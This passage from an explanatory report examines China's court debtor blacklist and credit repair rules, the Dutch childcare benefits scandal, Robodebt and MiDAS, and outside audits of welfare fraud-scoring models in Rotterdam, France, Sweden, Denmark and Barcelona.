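| January 2026 | 8.48 million listed debtors | Caixin |
| January to September 2026 | New listings down 1.04% | Supreme People's Court, October data |

The 8.87 million and 8.48 million figures are not comparable. The first includes everyone named since the list began, even people who had already left it, while the second appears to be the number on the list at one time. The figures for 2024 count instances of listing, so a person may appear twice if two courts listed them.

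The shrinking list doesn't in itself show that more debtors are complying, because the courts also changed whom they listed. Officials still present it as a success, and China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025) described it as a fall in the number of people and organisations that failed to comply. From 2024 the Supreme People's Court told judges to separate "dishonest" debtors from "incapable" ones, and its work report confirms that people with no assets should stay off the list. In 2025, while the list shrank, the number of enforcement cases that courts completed rose by 15.55%. There is also some evidence of better behaviour, as the share of civil judgments that people obeyed without enforcement rose by 2.7 percentage points. Zhu and Finder (2026), in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report*, point out that Party leaders review the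 court's report in draft and that its writers choose each example with care, so it is not a neutral source.

A shorter list also doesn't mean that fewer people face travel bans. Debtors whom a court leaves off the list because they lack assets can still be under a spending order, and these totals don't include those orders.

The biggest gap in the official figures is the number of listed debtors who had no money to pay. Without it, nobody can work out a false discovery rate for the list. The total of 2.821 million removals doesn't help, because it combines debtors who paid with those the courts released for other reasons. The courts' new emphasis on "incapable" debtors does suggest that the problem was large enough to need a campaign.

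### New rules in 2025 and 2026

The Chinese government has kept its blacklists but has been making them more orderly. The *Action Plan for Building the Social Credit System, 2024–2025* promised a central guideline and called for lists with more authority and deterrent force. The guideline came out in March 2025 and stressed fair procedures. The government used it as a basis for the *Measures for the Administration of Credit Repair*, which took effect on 1 April 2026.

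"Credit repair" means that someone who has corrected a violation can have the authorities stop publishing, sharing and using the record, and lift the penalties attached to it. Under the measures, minor violations normally stay unpublished, ordinary ones stay public for three months to a year, and serious ones for one to three years. The government website Credit China receives applications and passes them to the body that made the original finding. It is not allowed to charge a fee, and applicants should normally get an answer within ten working days.

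Economic Daily's *No Back Door to Credit Repair* (2026) explains that repairing a credit record never erases the facts and only changes the record's status from "not repaired" to "repaired". An office that keeps the file can still know about the old violation, though it should no longer penalise anyone for it. The court rules, by contrast, provide for deleting the entry from the debtor list, but copies may survive elsewhere. The repair measures require credit-information companies to update data they take from Credit China, but they don't require a news site to update a list of debtors' names it has published.

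Many people cannot tell which system holds the record that is hurting them. Liu complains in his Caixin column that a popular video treated public credit records, bank credit reports, court listings and shopping platform ratings as if Credit China could fix them all. People then go to the wrong office or fall for agents who sell "repair". Three years earlier, Quan, Xia and Zheng (2023) had already warned in *Nothing to Do with Central Bank Credit Reports!* that agents were charging high fees to remove bad bank records under rules that did not cover those records.

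The court debtor list is easy to confuse with China's other credit records and blacklists. Courts send the list to credit-reporting agencies, so one unpaid judgment can show up in more than one system. The central bank runs its own repair scheme, which hides overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower repaid them by the end of March 2026, according to its *Q&As on the Notice of the People's Bank of China*. China also has many other blacklists, including ones for refusing military service and for withholding migrant workers' wages. According to the Yinchuan Municipal Government's *Summary of Lists of Seriously Dishonest Entities*, each authority handles removal from its own list, so a court debtor has to go back to the court.

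The national financial regulator's rules for another list, announced in July, came into force on 1 October 2026. Zhao (2026), in *System for Managing Lists of Seriously Dishonest Entities Introduced*, describes three kinds of grounds for listing: obtaining loans by fraud, obtaining an official licence by deceit or bribery, and incurring certain penalties, such as the loss of a firm's licence. The regulator must tell people before it lists them and let them reply, and they can apply for early removal after a year. These steps protect people better than a general warning in an enforcement notice. But an economist quoted in the article praises the rules for restricting offenders everywhere once they have broken trust in one place, which is the principle behind joint punishment.

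### Whether the list helps creditors

One argument for the list is that it helps creditors, who include injured people and unpaid workers as well as banks. In the first nine months of 2026, Chinese courts fully enforced 39.66% of cases and recovered 49.48% of the money at stake. Creditors gain little from a judgment that the loser can ignore, and some losers do ignore judgments until the restrictions affect them. Zhejiang Online describes a man surnamed Wang from Xi'an who caused a car crash in another province and agreed to pay 4,200 yuan. He then refused to pay for about three years, assuming that a distant court couldn't make him. When he tried to fly with his child to university, he couldn't buy a plane ticket or a fast-train ticket, so he travelled to the court and paid.

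Wang evidently had the money, and the ban worked because it hurt him more than paying the debt did. It is harder to say how often this happens. The court attributes 17.1 million payments and settlements to listing and spending restrictions, but courts also freeze accounts, seize property and prosecute debtors. Some of these debtors would have paid anyway, and the court offers no comparison with similar debtors whom it did not list or restrict.

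The objection is that the restrictions can reduce the income a debtor needs to repay. A salesman who cannot take fast trains may lose customers, and a graduate whom the state will not hire may take longer to pay. The best evidence that officials accept this is the exceptions they have made. Courts can now give debtors who are willing to pay one to three months' grace before listing them. Under the 2026 repair measures, a company that is restructuring its debts can have restrictions lifted temporarily if they might interfere with the plan. In Anhui province, a court let a food company keep trading instead of forcing payment, and the company repaid 9 million yuan on schedule. The Supreme People's Court chose that case to illustrate its policy, so it shows that leniency can work but doesn't show how often.

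Debtors can also abuse leniency. One of Zhang's examples is a man who said he had cancer and needed to travel for treatment, then went gambling in Macau after the court lifted his restrictions. Courts need to be able to punish people like him and Gu, which is a reason to check carefully who has money, but not a reason to keep debtors who have none off trains.

Most of the relief so far suits businesses better than individuals. A company can restructure its debts or go bankrupt, while personal bankruptcy exists only in local pilots. In Shenzhen's first personal liquidation, the debtor had his remaining debts cancelled after four years of supervision. Xiamen's courts accepted 11 personal cases in the first four months of the city's scheme. In most of China, a person who honestly cannot pay may now stay off the list, but he still owes the money.

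## Public inquiries: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and two automated debt schemes

Dutch parents who had claimed childcare benefits could end up owing the state tens of thousands of euros, sometimes because of a missing signature or a small unpaid bill. The scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet in January 2021. Official inquiries, which could demand internal papers and question officials, suggest that most of the damage came from a harsh reading of the law. The tax authority also used a risk model that discriminated, and the scandal has become a standard example of an algorithm ruining families. Automated debt schemes in Australia and the US state of Michigan harmed people in much the same way without any learned risk score.

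### A benefit paid in advance

The Dutch state refunds part of what working or studying parents spend on registered childcare. In 2020 about 583,000 households received this benefit. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), low-income families can get back up to 96% of their costs and high-income families a third. The benefits office, then part of the tax authority, pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement afterwards. Families that have received too much must repay the difference.

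Paying in advance helps parents who could not otherwise afford childcare, but it makes fraud easier because the office pays before it can check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a gang that brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. Those people received a little cash and transport home. The office had been focusing more on fraud since 2011, partly because politicians wanted it to, and this case strengthened that focus.

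Amnesty International reports that the tax authority also had to show that its new fraud detection methods recovered enough money to cover their costs. Officials therefore had a reason to reclaim as much as they could, whether or not the parents had cheated.

### The risk classification model

From 2013 the benefits office used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications its staff should check. The model was separate from SyRI, a fraud-detection system that a Dutch court stopped in 2020, and from Rotterdam's welfare model. The office's director told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the model was meant to catch mistakes before the office paid out, so that parents would not face large repayments later.

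The office trained the model on past applications that it had classed as correct or incorrect. The model scored new applications from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those that more closely resembled the incorrect ones. It used several dozen factors, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider. Training produced a scorecard that assigned points to each factor, and once a month the software added up the points for every new or changed application. Although it used points, this was a risk model rather than a points scheme, and parents could not consult the scorecard.

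The label marked applications as incorrect, whether or not they were fraudulent. A mother who had misjudged her hours would get the same label as a gang using other people's identities. The label also depended on which applications the office had examined closely enough to find a mistake.

Amnesty International describes the model as "self-learning" and able to change how it worked without a programmer's instructions. But the data protection authority obtained eight scorecards dated between March 2016 and April 2019, and the tax authority said that it regularly updated the model. This suggests more ordinary periodic retraining, with the scorecard's points fixed between updates.

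One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Applicants without it got a higher risk score, although the director said this could not produce a high score on its own. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities and treated people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. The May 2018 scorecard gave 8 points for one value of this factor and −1 for the other. Those numbers alone don't show how often citizenship decided whether staff checked someone.

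The tax authority defended the factor by pointing out that foreigners must meet extra conditions to receive the benefit. For example, citizens of other EU countries must have registered with a Dutch municipality, and most people from outside the EU need a residence permit. But the model did not use registration or permit data. A German mother who had registered properly was as entitled to the benefit as her Dutch neighbour, yet the model raised her risk score. The data protection authority said that a factor combining nationality with residence status would have predicted entitlement better and relied less on nationality. It therefore found the processing unlawful and discriminatory.

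The documents prove that the model used citizenship from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority said that the model had done so since 2013, but nobody had documented the earlier training. The tax authority removed the factor because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict incorrect applications. It said this was because better public information and a better application form had reduced mistakes. It seems not to have asked before then whether using citizenship was fair.

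Amnesty International calls this racial profiling. The authority found discrimination by nationality but not enough evidence of racial discrimination, because it could not establish that the office had intended to distinguish people by ethnic origin or could have foreseen that it would. The treatment of dual nationals supports the authority's narrower finding, since the model assigned no extra risk to a Dutch woman for also holding a Turkish passport. However, the authority did not count how often the model selected people from each ethnic group, and citizenship could still have worked as a proxy for ethnic origin.

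### Which decisions were automatic

Accounts differ on whether a computer or officials decided to accuse parents of fraud and take their money. The data protection authority's description of the process largely resolves this disagreement.

For an ordinary application, the software calculated the benefit from the details the parent had entered and drew up a draft award. Once a month it turned the waiting drafts into formal decisions and prepared the payments, with no official involved. The authority accepted this as lawful because the software applied fixed legal conditions to each parent's circumstances, the office had too many applications for its staff to handle, and parents could object and go to court. The same process could refuse applicants who did not meet those conditions.

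An application with a high risk score left this automatic process and went to an official, who could check the details, phone the parent, write for evidence or invite her to the counter. The official then decided whether to approve the claim. The computer could approve a low-scoring application without an official, but a high score alone was not enough to refuse a benefit or order a repayment.

The two reports also differ on what happened to payments in the meantime. Amnesty International writes that selection by the model immediately suspended a parent's benefits, and cites the authority's report. But according to the cited passage, selection could hold up the draft decision and so delay payment of the new amount, and the office usually asked for evidence. A delay can still seriously harm a parent whose childcare bill is due, but it is less drastic than immediately suspending benefits for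 every selected family.

Having an official make the decision gave parents limited protection. Officials could not see which factors had produced a score, so they had to check everything or guess what looked wrong. They could see the applicant's nationality on their screens, though. When they found a mistake, the rules gave them little discretion to treat it as minor.

### From a small mistake to an unpayable debt

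Suppose the model ranks a mother's application near the top of the monthly list. Her childcare costs €10,000 a year, the benefit covers €9,000, and she must pay the remaining €1,000. The office delays her benefit payment and asks for her contract and receipts. She can show that she paid €600 of her share, but not the other €400.

If the office had paid the same 90% on the €9,600 she could prove, her benefit would have been €8,640 and she would have owed €360. But for years it followed an "all-or-nothing" reading of the law, under which a parent who missed any condition had no right to any benefit for the year. So she owed the whole €9,000, 25 times as much. Amnesty International found that a missing signature on the contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's share, was enough to trigger full repayment.

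This reading hurt poor families most, regardless of who had selected them or why. With the same childcare bill and the same missing receipt, a family entitled to 96% of the cost would have had to repay €9,600, and a high-income family entitled to a third about €3,330.

Amnesty International writes that when parents asked which information was false or which document was missing, the tax authority often did not answer and consistently refused to explain its decisions. As a result, parents often couldn't find out what they had done wrong or which documents they still needed to send.

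A debt of €9,000 might have been manageable over several years, but parents whom the office regarded as fraudsters could lose the right to repay in instalments. This happened if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, because the office then assumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without looking at their conduct. Officials used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. The mother in our example crosses it only because of the all-or-nothing reading, since a proportionate debt would have been €360.

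According to Amnesty International, the results included bankruptcy, eviction, illness and divorce. Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. Officials at the social affairs ministry had already warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who did not know the rules, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry that heard witnesses under oath.

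Parents could appeal, but it didn't help much because the judges applied the same rule as the officials. The parliamentary committee found that administrative judges had for years upheld a ruthless application of the law that went beyond what it prescribed. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, abandoned the all-or-nothing reading only in October 2019.

### Group investigations and the search for Ghanaian applicants

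Many of the worst cases started with a special team, known as CAF, rather than with the model. The tax authority set up CAF in 2013 to look for organised fraud, often by childcare agencies. When CAF suspected an agency, it could pursue all of the agency's customers. The committee criticised what officials called the "80/20" approach, which assumed that about 80% of these parents were at fault and accepted that the rest would suffer. In effect, officials tolerated a false discovery rate of about 20%, which nobody had measured. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report on one such investigation, CAF 11, found that the authority had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness.

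The most notorious search began with an alert about income tax returns. Tax inspectors noticed that up to 40 people a day were filing returns from one internet address, which they linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. Between 120 and 150 people were involved, and nearly all had claimed donation deductions to which they were not entitled. The inspectors suspected that someone was exploiting these people. In January 2014 the benefits office responded by searching for everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, and found 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit.

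The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not find out why an alert about at most 150 people had led to a search of more than 6,000. The office's own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse, and suggested that any pattern was more likely to be limited to one part of Amsterdam. The tax authority later called the search disproportionate. It said it had not investigated the Ghanaian applicants further, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not confirm this.

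A month later the office did the same to Bulgarian applicants, after two identity numbers from an earlier fraud case became active again. It found 363 people, considered 246 of them risky and decided to summon them to the counter by letter. In both cases an official had asked for a list of people by nationality. The risk model could not have produced these lists, because it recorded only whether someone was Dutch.

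Searches like these were routine. In July 2013 an official ordered monthly figures on applications by nationality, to see whether any group had become unusually active. Fraud investigators routinely requested the nationalities of people connected with a suspicious agency, because they believed that a group with a shared background might be organised. In the nine months after May 2018 the office ran 213 such searches. Every one returned nationality, even if nobody had asked for it, because the standard form included it. The data protection authority found no evidence that this had ever helped a fraud investigation.

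The office also kept data it no longer needed. Until 2014 the population register had supplied the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which make no difference to entitlement. In May 2018 the benefits system still held two nationalities for 1.4 million people, and some of the records of Dutch citizens were still there two years later. Investigators could use these data for purposes unrelated to deciding who qualified.

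Establishing all this required an inquiry with legal powers. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority in writing that it held no data on second nationalities and did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. Almost two years later the director of the benefits office admitted that the first statement was wrong and the second was not entirely complete. An employee had also deleted the results of the monthly searches, and only one survived, in a colleague's files.

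### How much the model caused

Amnesty International is more careful than many of the people who cite it. It calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to discrimination. Jesse Frederik, a journalist at the Dutch news site De Correspondent, gives the model even less weight. In a 2020 article whose title translates as "Tens of thousands of victims, but no perpetrators", he argues that the law and government policy caused most of the harm, and that politicians, officials and judges brought it about while trying to apply the rules.

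The parliamentary committee appears to support him. It blamed parliament and the cabinet for inflexible laws without a hardship clause, the tax authority for treating parents as a group rather than as individuals, and the courts for failing to protect them. But its terms of reference excluded risk profiles that used nationality, so its silence about the model is not evidence that the model was harmless. The data protection authority studied the model to decide whether the office had used nationality lawfully. Neither inquiry set out to count how many of the ruined families the office had first noticed because of a high score.

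One employee said that staff received the 100 applications with the highest scores. If he is right, a monthly run would mean 1,200 applications a year, or about 8,400 between 2013 and 2019. That is a rough upper limit on how many parents lost their benefit after being selected this way, since some would have kept it, and the scandal affected tens of thousands. However, the office told the National Ombudsman that in principle its staff checked every application with a score above 0.8 and then added the highest of the rest, so the limit could be much higher.

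The model's role in the group investigations is clearer. The tax authority said that the CAF team did not use the model to choose its cases, but sometimes looked up the scores of people already under suspicion. This was scope creep, because the office had built the scores to find applications that needed checking. High scores, which citizenship had helped to raise, may have made investigators more confident in a weak suspicion.

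Without the model, the office would still have chosen some applications to check, pursued the customers of suspect agencies and demanded full repayment for small mistakes. Without the all-or-nothing rule, foreigners would still have faced more delays and demands for paperwork because of the model, but the mother in our example would have owed €360. On this comparison, Frederik is right about the debts, because a legal rule made small mistakes ruinous and would also have applied to families selected by a perfectly fair model.

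His argument is weaker if "the law" means the text that parliament passed. The Council of State dropped the all-or-nothing reading before parliament changed the statute, so the statute had evidently allowed a milder one. Officials and judges had chosen the harsh reading and kept it for years after the first warnings.

Using the model was wrong regardless of how much of the debt it caused. It made foreigners more likely to face a check because of a characteristic that did not determine whether they qualified, and neither they nor the official on their case could see this. Computable reports that in December 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality. The fine covered the stored second nationalities and the fraud searches as well as the model. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van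 Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, confirms that the state secretary had endorsed the authority's findings.

### Compensation and the rulings of 2026

The cabinet promised victims a fixed payment of €30,000, or more if they had lost more. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received money. The state has since compensated about 44,000 people. In June 2026 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of them had not been victims.

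If NRC is right, fewer than 24,000 of the people compensated were real victims, so the number compensated is a poor measure of how many the scandal harmed. But the government had ruined families by demanding perfect paperwork, and it had good reason not to demand it again. The fixed payment let it help people quickly, though it also went to some who had lost little or nothing.

Some payments are much larger than €30,000. In July, Eerenberg (2026), the state secretary responsible, answered questions from parliament about a mother who had received €430,250. The office had recognised her based on her own account, and because it had allegedly shown institutional bias when it reclaimed her benefit after she failed to respond. Her account may well be accurate, but the case shows how much can depend on what a parent says.

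Other parents are still waiting. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) told parliament in February that the office had finished the last full assessments, but that some parents with additional losses had already waited a long time for a final settlement. The government's report on the first half of the year, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026), says that a new route for settling these losses has sped up. The Council of State seems less confident. It ruled on 2 December that it could not set a realistic deadline for overdue decisions on actual losses, according to Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026). It will keep giving the office two weeks each time, although it evidently doubts that this is realistic.

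The state has also had to consider people who never claimed the benefit themselves. The progress report that Palmen (2026), then state secretary, sent in February covers schemes for children, former partners and bereaved relatives. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm suffered by one affected parent's children, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The judgment concerns that family, but other children will probably rely on it. Eight days after the judgment, three members of parliament put questions to the government about it in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

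Their questions also covered a Council of State ruling from the same day on the "deliberate intent or gross negligence" classification. Parents who suspect that the office wrongly classified them this way can apply for a payment. Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026) explains that if the office refuses and the parent goes to court, the office must now disclose more about what its systems contain. Some parents still have to go to court to find out what the office recorded about them, years after the scandal became public.

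### Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic to identify possible benefit debts. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based their entitlement on what they earned in that fortnight. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight of the year. If this was more than they had reported while on benefits, the system sent them a request to explain the difference and could raise a debt if they couldn't.

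For example, a man might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose his job and live on benefits for the other half. His annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. He correctly reports earning nothing while unemployed, but the calculation makes it look as though he hid A$1,000 in each of those fortnights. To clear himself, he might need payslips from several years earlier.

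Before Robodebt, officials investigated such differences themselves, for example by asking employers for records. The scheme moved that work to the person under suspicion, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In early 2017 the government acknowledged that about one in five people who received a first letter owed nothing. It said this showed the system was working as intended, because the letter was only a request for information.

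The calculation was unlawful as well as unreliable. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. In 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had warned before the scheme started that averaging was unlawful.

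From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud automatically. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between claimants' records and employers' records. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, which caused the same kind of error as Robodebt's averaging. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer in time, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding without any employee looking at the case. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

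The agency later reviewed about 40,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and found that 85% were wrong. An earlier review of some 22,000 findings had put this false discovery rate at 93%. The state refunded about US$21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another US$20 million to settle a lawsuit.

| | Dutch childcare benefit | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system found people | Risk model, fraud alerts and searches by officials | Annual income averaged over fortnights | Mismatched records and unanswered questionnaires |
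| Learned risk score | Yes, for some cases | No | No |
| People affected | About 44,000 compensated, many of whom NRC says were not victims | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | About 40,000 fully automated fraud findings |
| Known error rate | None for the model | About one in five first letters led to no debt | 85% of fully automated findings |

The Australian and American figures show that a government can wrongly accuse huge numbers of people using simple rules, as long as accusations are easy to make and the accused have to prove their innocence. With a better prediction model, Robodebt would still have been unlawful, and a Michigan claimant would still not have known that a questionnaire was waiting in an old account. The figures are not evidence of how accurate the Dutch model was.

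Fraud findings were often wrong even when an employee was involved. Michigan's agency also reviewed about 22,600 findings in which a person had played some part, and in 44% of them the accused had not committed fraud. That is about half the error rate of the fully automated findings, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

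## Outside audits: welfare and public-service models in use

Journalists, campaigners and auditing firms usually lack the legal powers of the Dutch inquiries, so what they can find out depends on what an agency gives them. With enough access, they can test the model directly by altering people's details and seeing whose score rises.

### How an outsider tests a model

To test whether a welfare model treats women worse than men, an auditor can take a man's file, change only "man" to "woman", and score both versions. Any difference in score must come from that change, and repeating the test on thousands of files shows its average effect.

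She can also leave the files as they are and compare the shares of women and men that the model flags. The two tests can give different results. If the women on the list are younger than the men, and the model gives young people high scores, it will flag a larger share of women even if it ignores gender.

Neither test shows whether the flags are right. She needs the results of investigations to work out how often the model flags blameless people in each group. Results for people the agency chose at random are the most useful, because they include rule-breakers the model would have missed.

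| What the auditor has | What it can show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial documents | Which records the agency uses and what it is looking for | Denmark |
| Code that includes the model's weights | How much each fact adds to a score | France |
| The trained model and data on real people | Which changes raise a score and which groups the model flags | Rotterdam |
| Results of investigations, some of them random | How often the model is wrong about each group | Sweden |
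| Records of decisions, without the model | At which step a group drops out | Barcelona |

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that auditors need to know what happened to people more than they need access to a model's inner workings. The Rotterdam case supports this. Auditors there had nearly everything except the results of investigations, so they could not tell whether the model was wrong more often about some groups.

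### Rotterdam

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked governments across Europe for their welfare models. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over a trained model and the code that built it. The city refused to release the training data but sent charts of it. The file behind the charts also contained the records themselves, without names or addresses. Rotterdam said this should not have happened. The journalists kept the data for their analysis and decided to delete it after publication.

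Rotterdam used the model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients each year. Officials typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores. Some only had to send in bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there.

The city built the model with the consultancy Accenture. It used 500 gradient-boosted decision trees, the same method as in the food-aid simulation. Each tree used the answers to up to nine questions about a person, such as whether the person was female. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, marital status and the length of a person's current or last relationship. About 20 concerned language, and dozens recorded appointments and other contact with the welfare office. The inputs also included caseworkers' subjective assessments,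 even their comments on how a person looked.

The city trained the model on people it had already investigated, about 12,700 judging by Lighthouse Reports' figures. It had picked some at random and others because of anonymous tips, an earlier version of the model, or "theme" investigations, such as one covering all the young men on welfare in a neighbourhood. A model trained only on such cases can learn patterns from the investigators' habits as well as the claimants'. Each case was labelled "fraud" or "no fraud", but "fraud" included honest mistakes.

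These people were not typical of the city's claimants. About half had broken a rule, compared with 21% of a random sample. Only 52 were under 27, while a representative group of that size would have included about 880. Yet age affected the risk scores far more than any other input, and the highest scores went to the youngest people, the group the model had the least evidence about.

To isolate the effect of a detail, the journalists made copies of the whole dataset. They gave everyone in a copy the same value for that detail and used a different value in each copy. They then counted how many people in each copy scored above the cutoff for the top 10%.

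| Change to everyone's file | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 1.25 times as high |
| Weak Dutch instead of strong Dutch | 2.2 times as high |
| Mother with money problems instead of a man with the opposite traits | Almost 3 times as high |
| Migrant mother instead of single Dutch man | More than 5 times as high |

Changing everyone's gender to female in the data raised the average score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it made people 25% more likely to be flagged. When an office investigates only the people with the highest estimated risk, a small difference in that estimate can greatly affect who is investigated.

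The method also shows when a group scores high for reasons other than the trait that defines it. Real parents appeared among the top scorers at almost 1.7 times their share of the data. But when the journalists changed every record to show a parent of one child, the share above the line was only 1.09 times the normal level. Most of the gap therefore came from other characteristics associated with being a parent, such as having been in a relationship.

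The language inputs are the strongest evidence of ethnic profiling, although the pattern is mixed. People who spoke a language other than Dutch were over-represented among the high scorers, but Turkish speakers, like Dutch speakers, were under-represented. Many people had the language code "0", which pushed them towards the top of the list, and the city admitted it did not know what the code meant.

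The model predicted poorly. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that find a broken rule, the model raised it from 21% to about 32%. In 1,000 investigations, the city would catch about 315 people instead of 210 and would still investigate about 685 who had done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, since finding 105 more cases is useful to a city, but it is a small gain for ranking 30,000 people by their relationships and command of Dutch.

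The journalists did not have the results of investigations, so they could not tell whether migrant mothers broke the rules more often. The tests also covered only the model from 2020 and 2021, and some of the altered profiles were unlikely, such as someone over 60 with a toddler.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings, which matched its own tests. It had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. It later concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The model's code included a script to check whether it flagged too many people of a particular gender, age or district, but the city confirmed that nobody had used the script. When Lighthouse Reports published, the city was working on a replacement and would not share details.

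### France

The model used by Cnaf, the French family benefits agency, covers nearly half the country's population, whereas Rotterdam's covered one city. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that is suing the agency, reports in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that the model analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores every month. According to Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition*, people with high scores can face an inspector who searches their home, questions their neighbours and goes through their bank records.

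The French model is a logistic regression, which is much easier to read than Rotterdam's 500 trees. It gives each fact about a household a fixed weight, adds the weights and converts the total, s, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). In its 2023 analysis of the code, La Quadrature du Net found weights from −0.81 to +0.89, according to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale. A weight of +0.89 multiplies the odds by about 2.4, which would raise a 10% risk to about 21%. Low income, unemployment, and receiving the minimum income or disability benefits all increased a household's score.

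Cnaf and its critics give very different figures for the model's role, but both can be correct because they count different kinds of checks. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) attributes less than 1% of checks to the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports found that the model had flagged seven in ten of the people who faced the most invasive investigations. Almost all of the 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic database comparisons, which a family may never notice. The model selected 6.5% of the 2.5 million checks that staff carried out, or about 160,000. Cnaf's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) reports only 83,196 on-site checks in 2025, and seven in ten of those would be about 58,000. The model could easily have selected that many and still account for under 1% of all checks.

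The agency can fairly claim that the model finds fraud. Cnaf (2026) attributes 26% of the fraud detected to it, a large share for so few checks. This may be partly because staff follow up the model's flags with home visits, which find more than database comparisons do, regardless of how the household was selected.

In January 2026 Cnaf replaced its 2018 model with a new version and published the code. The new version identifies households that the agency has probably overpaid by more than €600 in six months. It doesn't use nationality, gender, address, previous checks or how often people log in to their accounts. It still uses income, because Cnaf considers a household's economic situation unavoidable in such a model. This is partly reasonable, since a wrongly declared income can distort the benefits that depend on it. But it also means that inspectors will continue to visit mostly poor households.

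The new version was still running in April 2026. In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations had asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to ban the scoring. Ten more joined them in January 2026, when they expected a hearing that spring. They say the Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, told the court that the model discriminates, and that an internal Cnaf study from 2025 acknowledged discriminatory effects. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), the study covered both the old model and the new one. The ombudsman's later report, *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), describes the use of algorithms across French welfare bodies as uneven but strongly encouraged.

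### Sweden and Denmark

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a model to look for fraud among parents claiming benefits to stay home with a sick child. It refused to share the model with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, so the journalists obtained the results of about 6,000 investigations from 2017, some chosen at random, which a government inspectorate had collected. In November 2024 they reported that the model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without a degree more often than others. This comparison was impossible in Rotterdam. Sweden's data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025 and closed it that November because the agency had stopped using the model.

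In Denmark, Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* examined the benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark, which was using up to 60 models to look for fraud when the report came out in November 2024. One, called "Really Single", searched for claimants who might be hiding a partner and treated unusual living arrangements as a warning sign. Another prioritized people with ties to countries outside the European Economic Area for investigation. Amnesty received redacted documents but not the data it needed to test the models, so it could show that the authority had chosen to treat foreign ties as suspicious, but not how often the flags were wrong.

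### A job service in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service, uses a commercial platform called TalentClue to filter and rank candidates, and has no risk model. An analyst reads an employer's vacancy, chooses search terms and enters them into the platform. The analyst then draws up a shortlist and sends it to the employer. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) followed about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs through the seven stages of this process, from September 2017 to September 2022.

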